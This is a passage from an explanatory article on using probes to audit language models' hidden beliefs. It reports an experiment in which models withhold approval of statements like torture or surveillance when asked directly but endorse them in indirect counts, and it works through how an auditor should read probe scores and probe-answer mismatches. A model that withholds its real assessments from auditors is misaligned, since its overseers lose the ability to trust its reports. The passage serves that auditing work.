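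Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved none of the sensitive statements when Chupilkin asked for a yes or no, but its counts rose for torture, mass surveillance, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. GPT-5's rose only for surveillance, which it also approved of when asked directly. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" had no effect on any model, so the length of the list does not explain the results. Chupilkin describes them as evaluative tendencies and not as true beliefs. They can show that a model withholds approval when asked directly, but the approval is not knowledge about torture or surveillance. (The word "sometimes" also makes the statements fairly easy to accept.)

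### What an auditor can conclude from one score

How much a score should change an auditor's mind depends on whether it goes with or against the lean that the auditor suspects. Suppose that a probe gives a low score to a claim that liberals reject, and that the auditor previously thought the claim was as likely to be true as false. If the probe is a direct translator that is right 90% of the time, the chance that the claim is false rises to 90%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the probe is a simulator of liberals instead, which would score the claim low in any case. The low score is then only

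(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7

times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The chance that it is false rises only to 63%.

A high score for the same claim would be much stronger evidence. The simulator of liberals would never produce one, so the score must have come from the direct translator, and the chance that the claim is true rises to the full 90%. An auditor who suspects a liberal lean should therefore pay most attention to scores that contradict liberals. This assumes that the only alternative to direct translation is simulating liberals. If the probe might also be simulating conservatives, perhaps because of something in the prompt, a high score is weaker evidence too.

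An auditor can also compare the probe's score with the model's answer. If the model denies a claim that the probe scores as true, and the probe is reliable on settled claims about the same topic, the model may be withholding something. This mismatch justifies asking again in other contexts and checking the records. It does not show that the claim is true, because a probe can only be as accurate as the model's belief, as Hollinsworth and colleagues point out.

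Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a fact-checker and a probe are each wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1%. If the probe has learned the fact-checker's lean, they could both be wrong about the same 10%, and the auditor would learn nothing new from their agreement.
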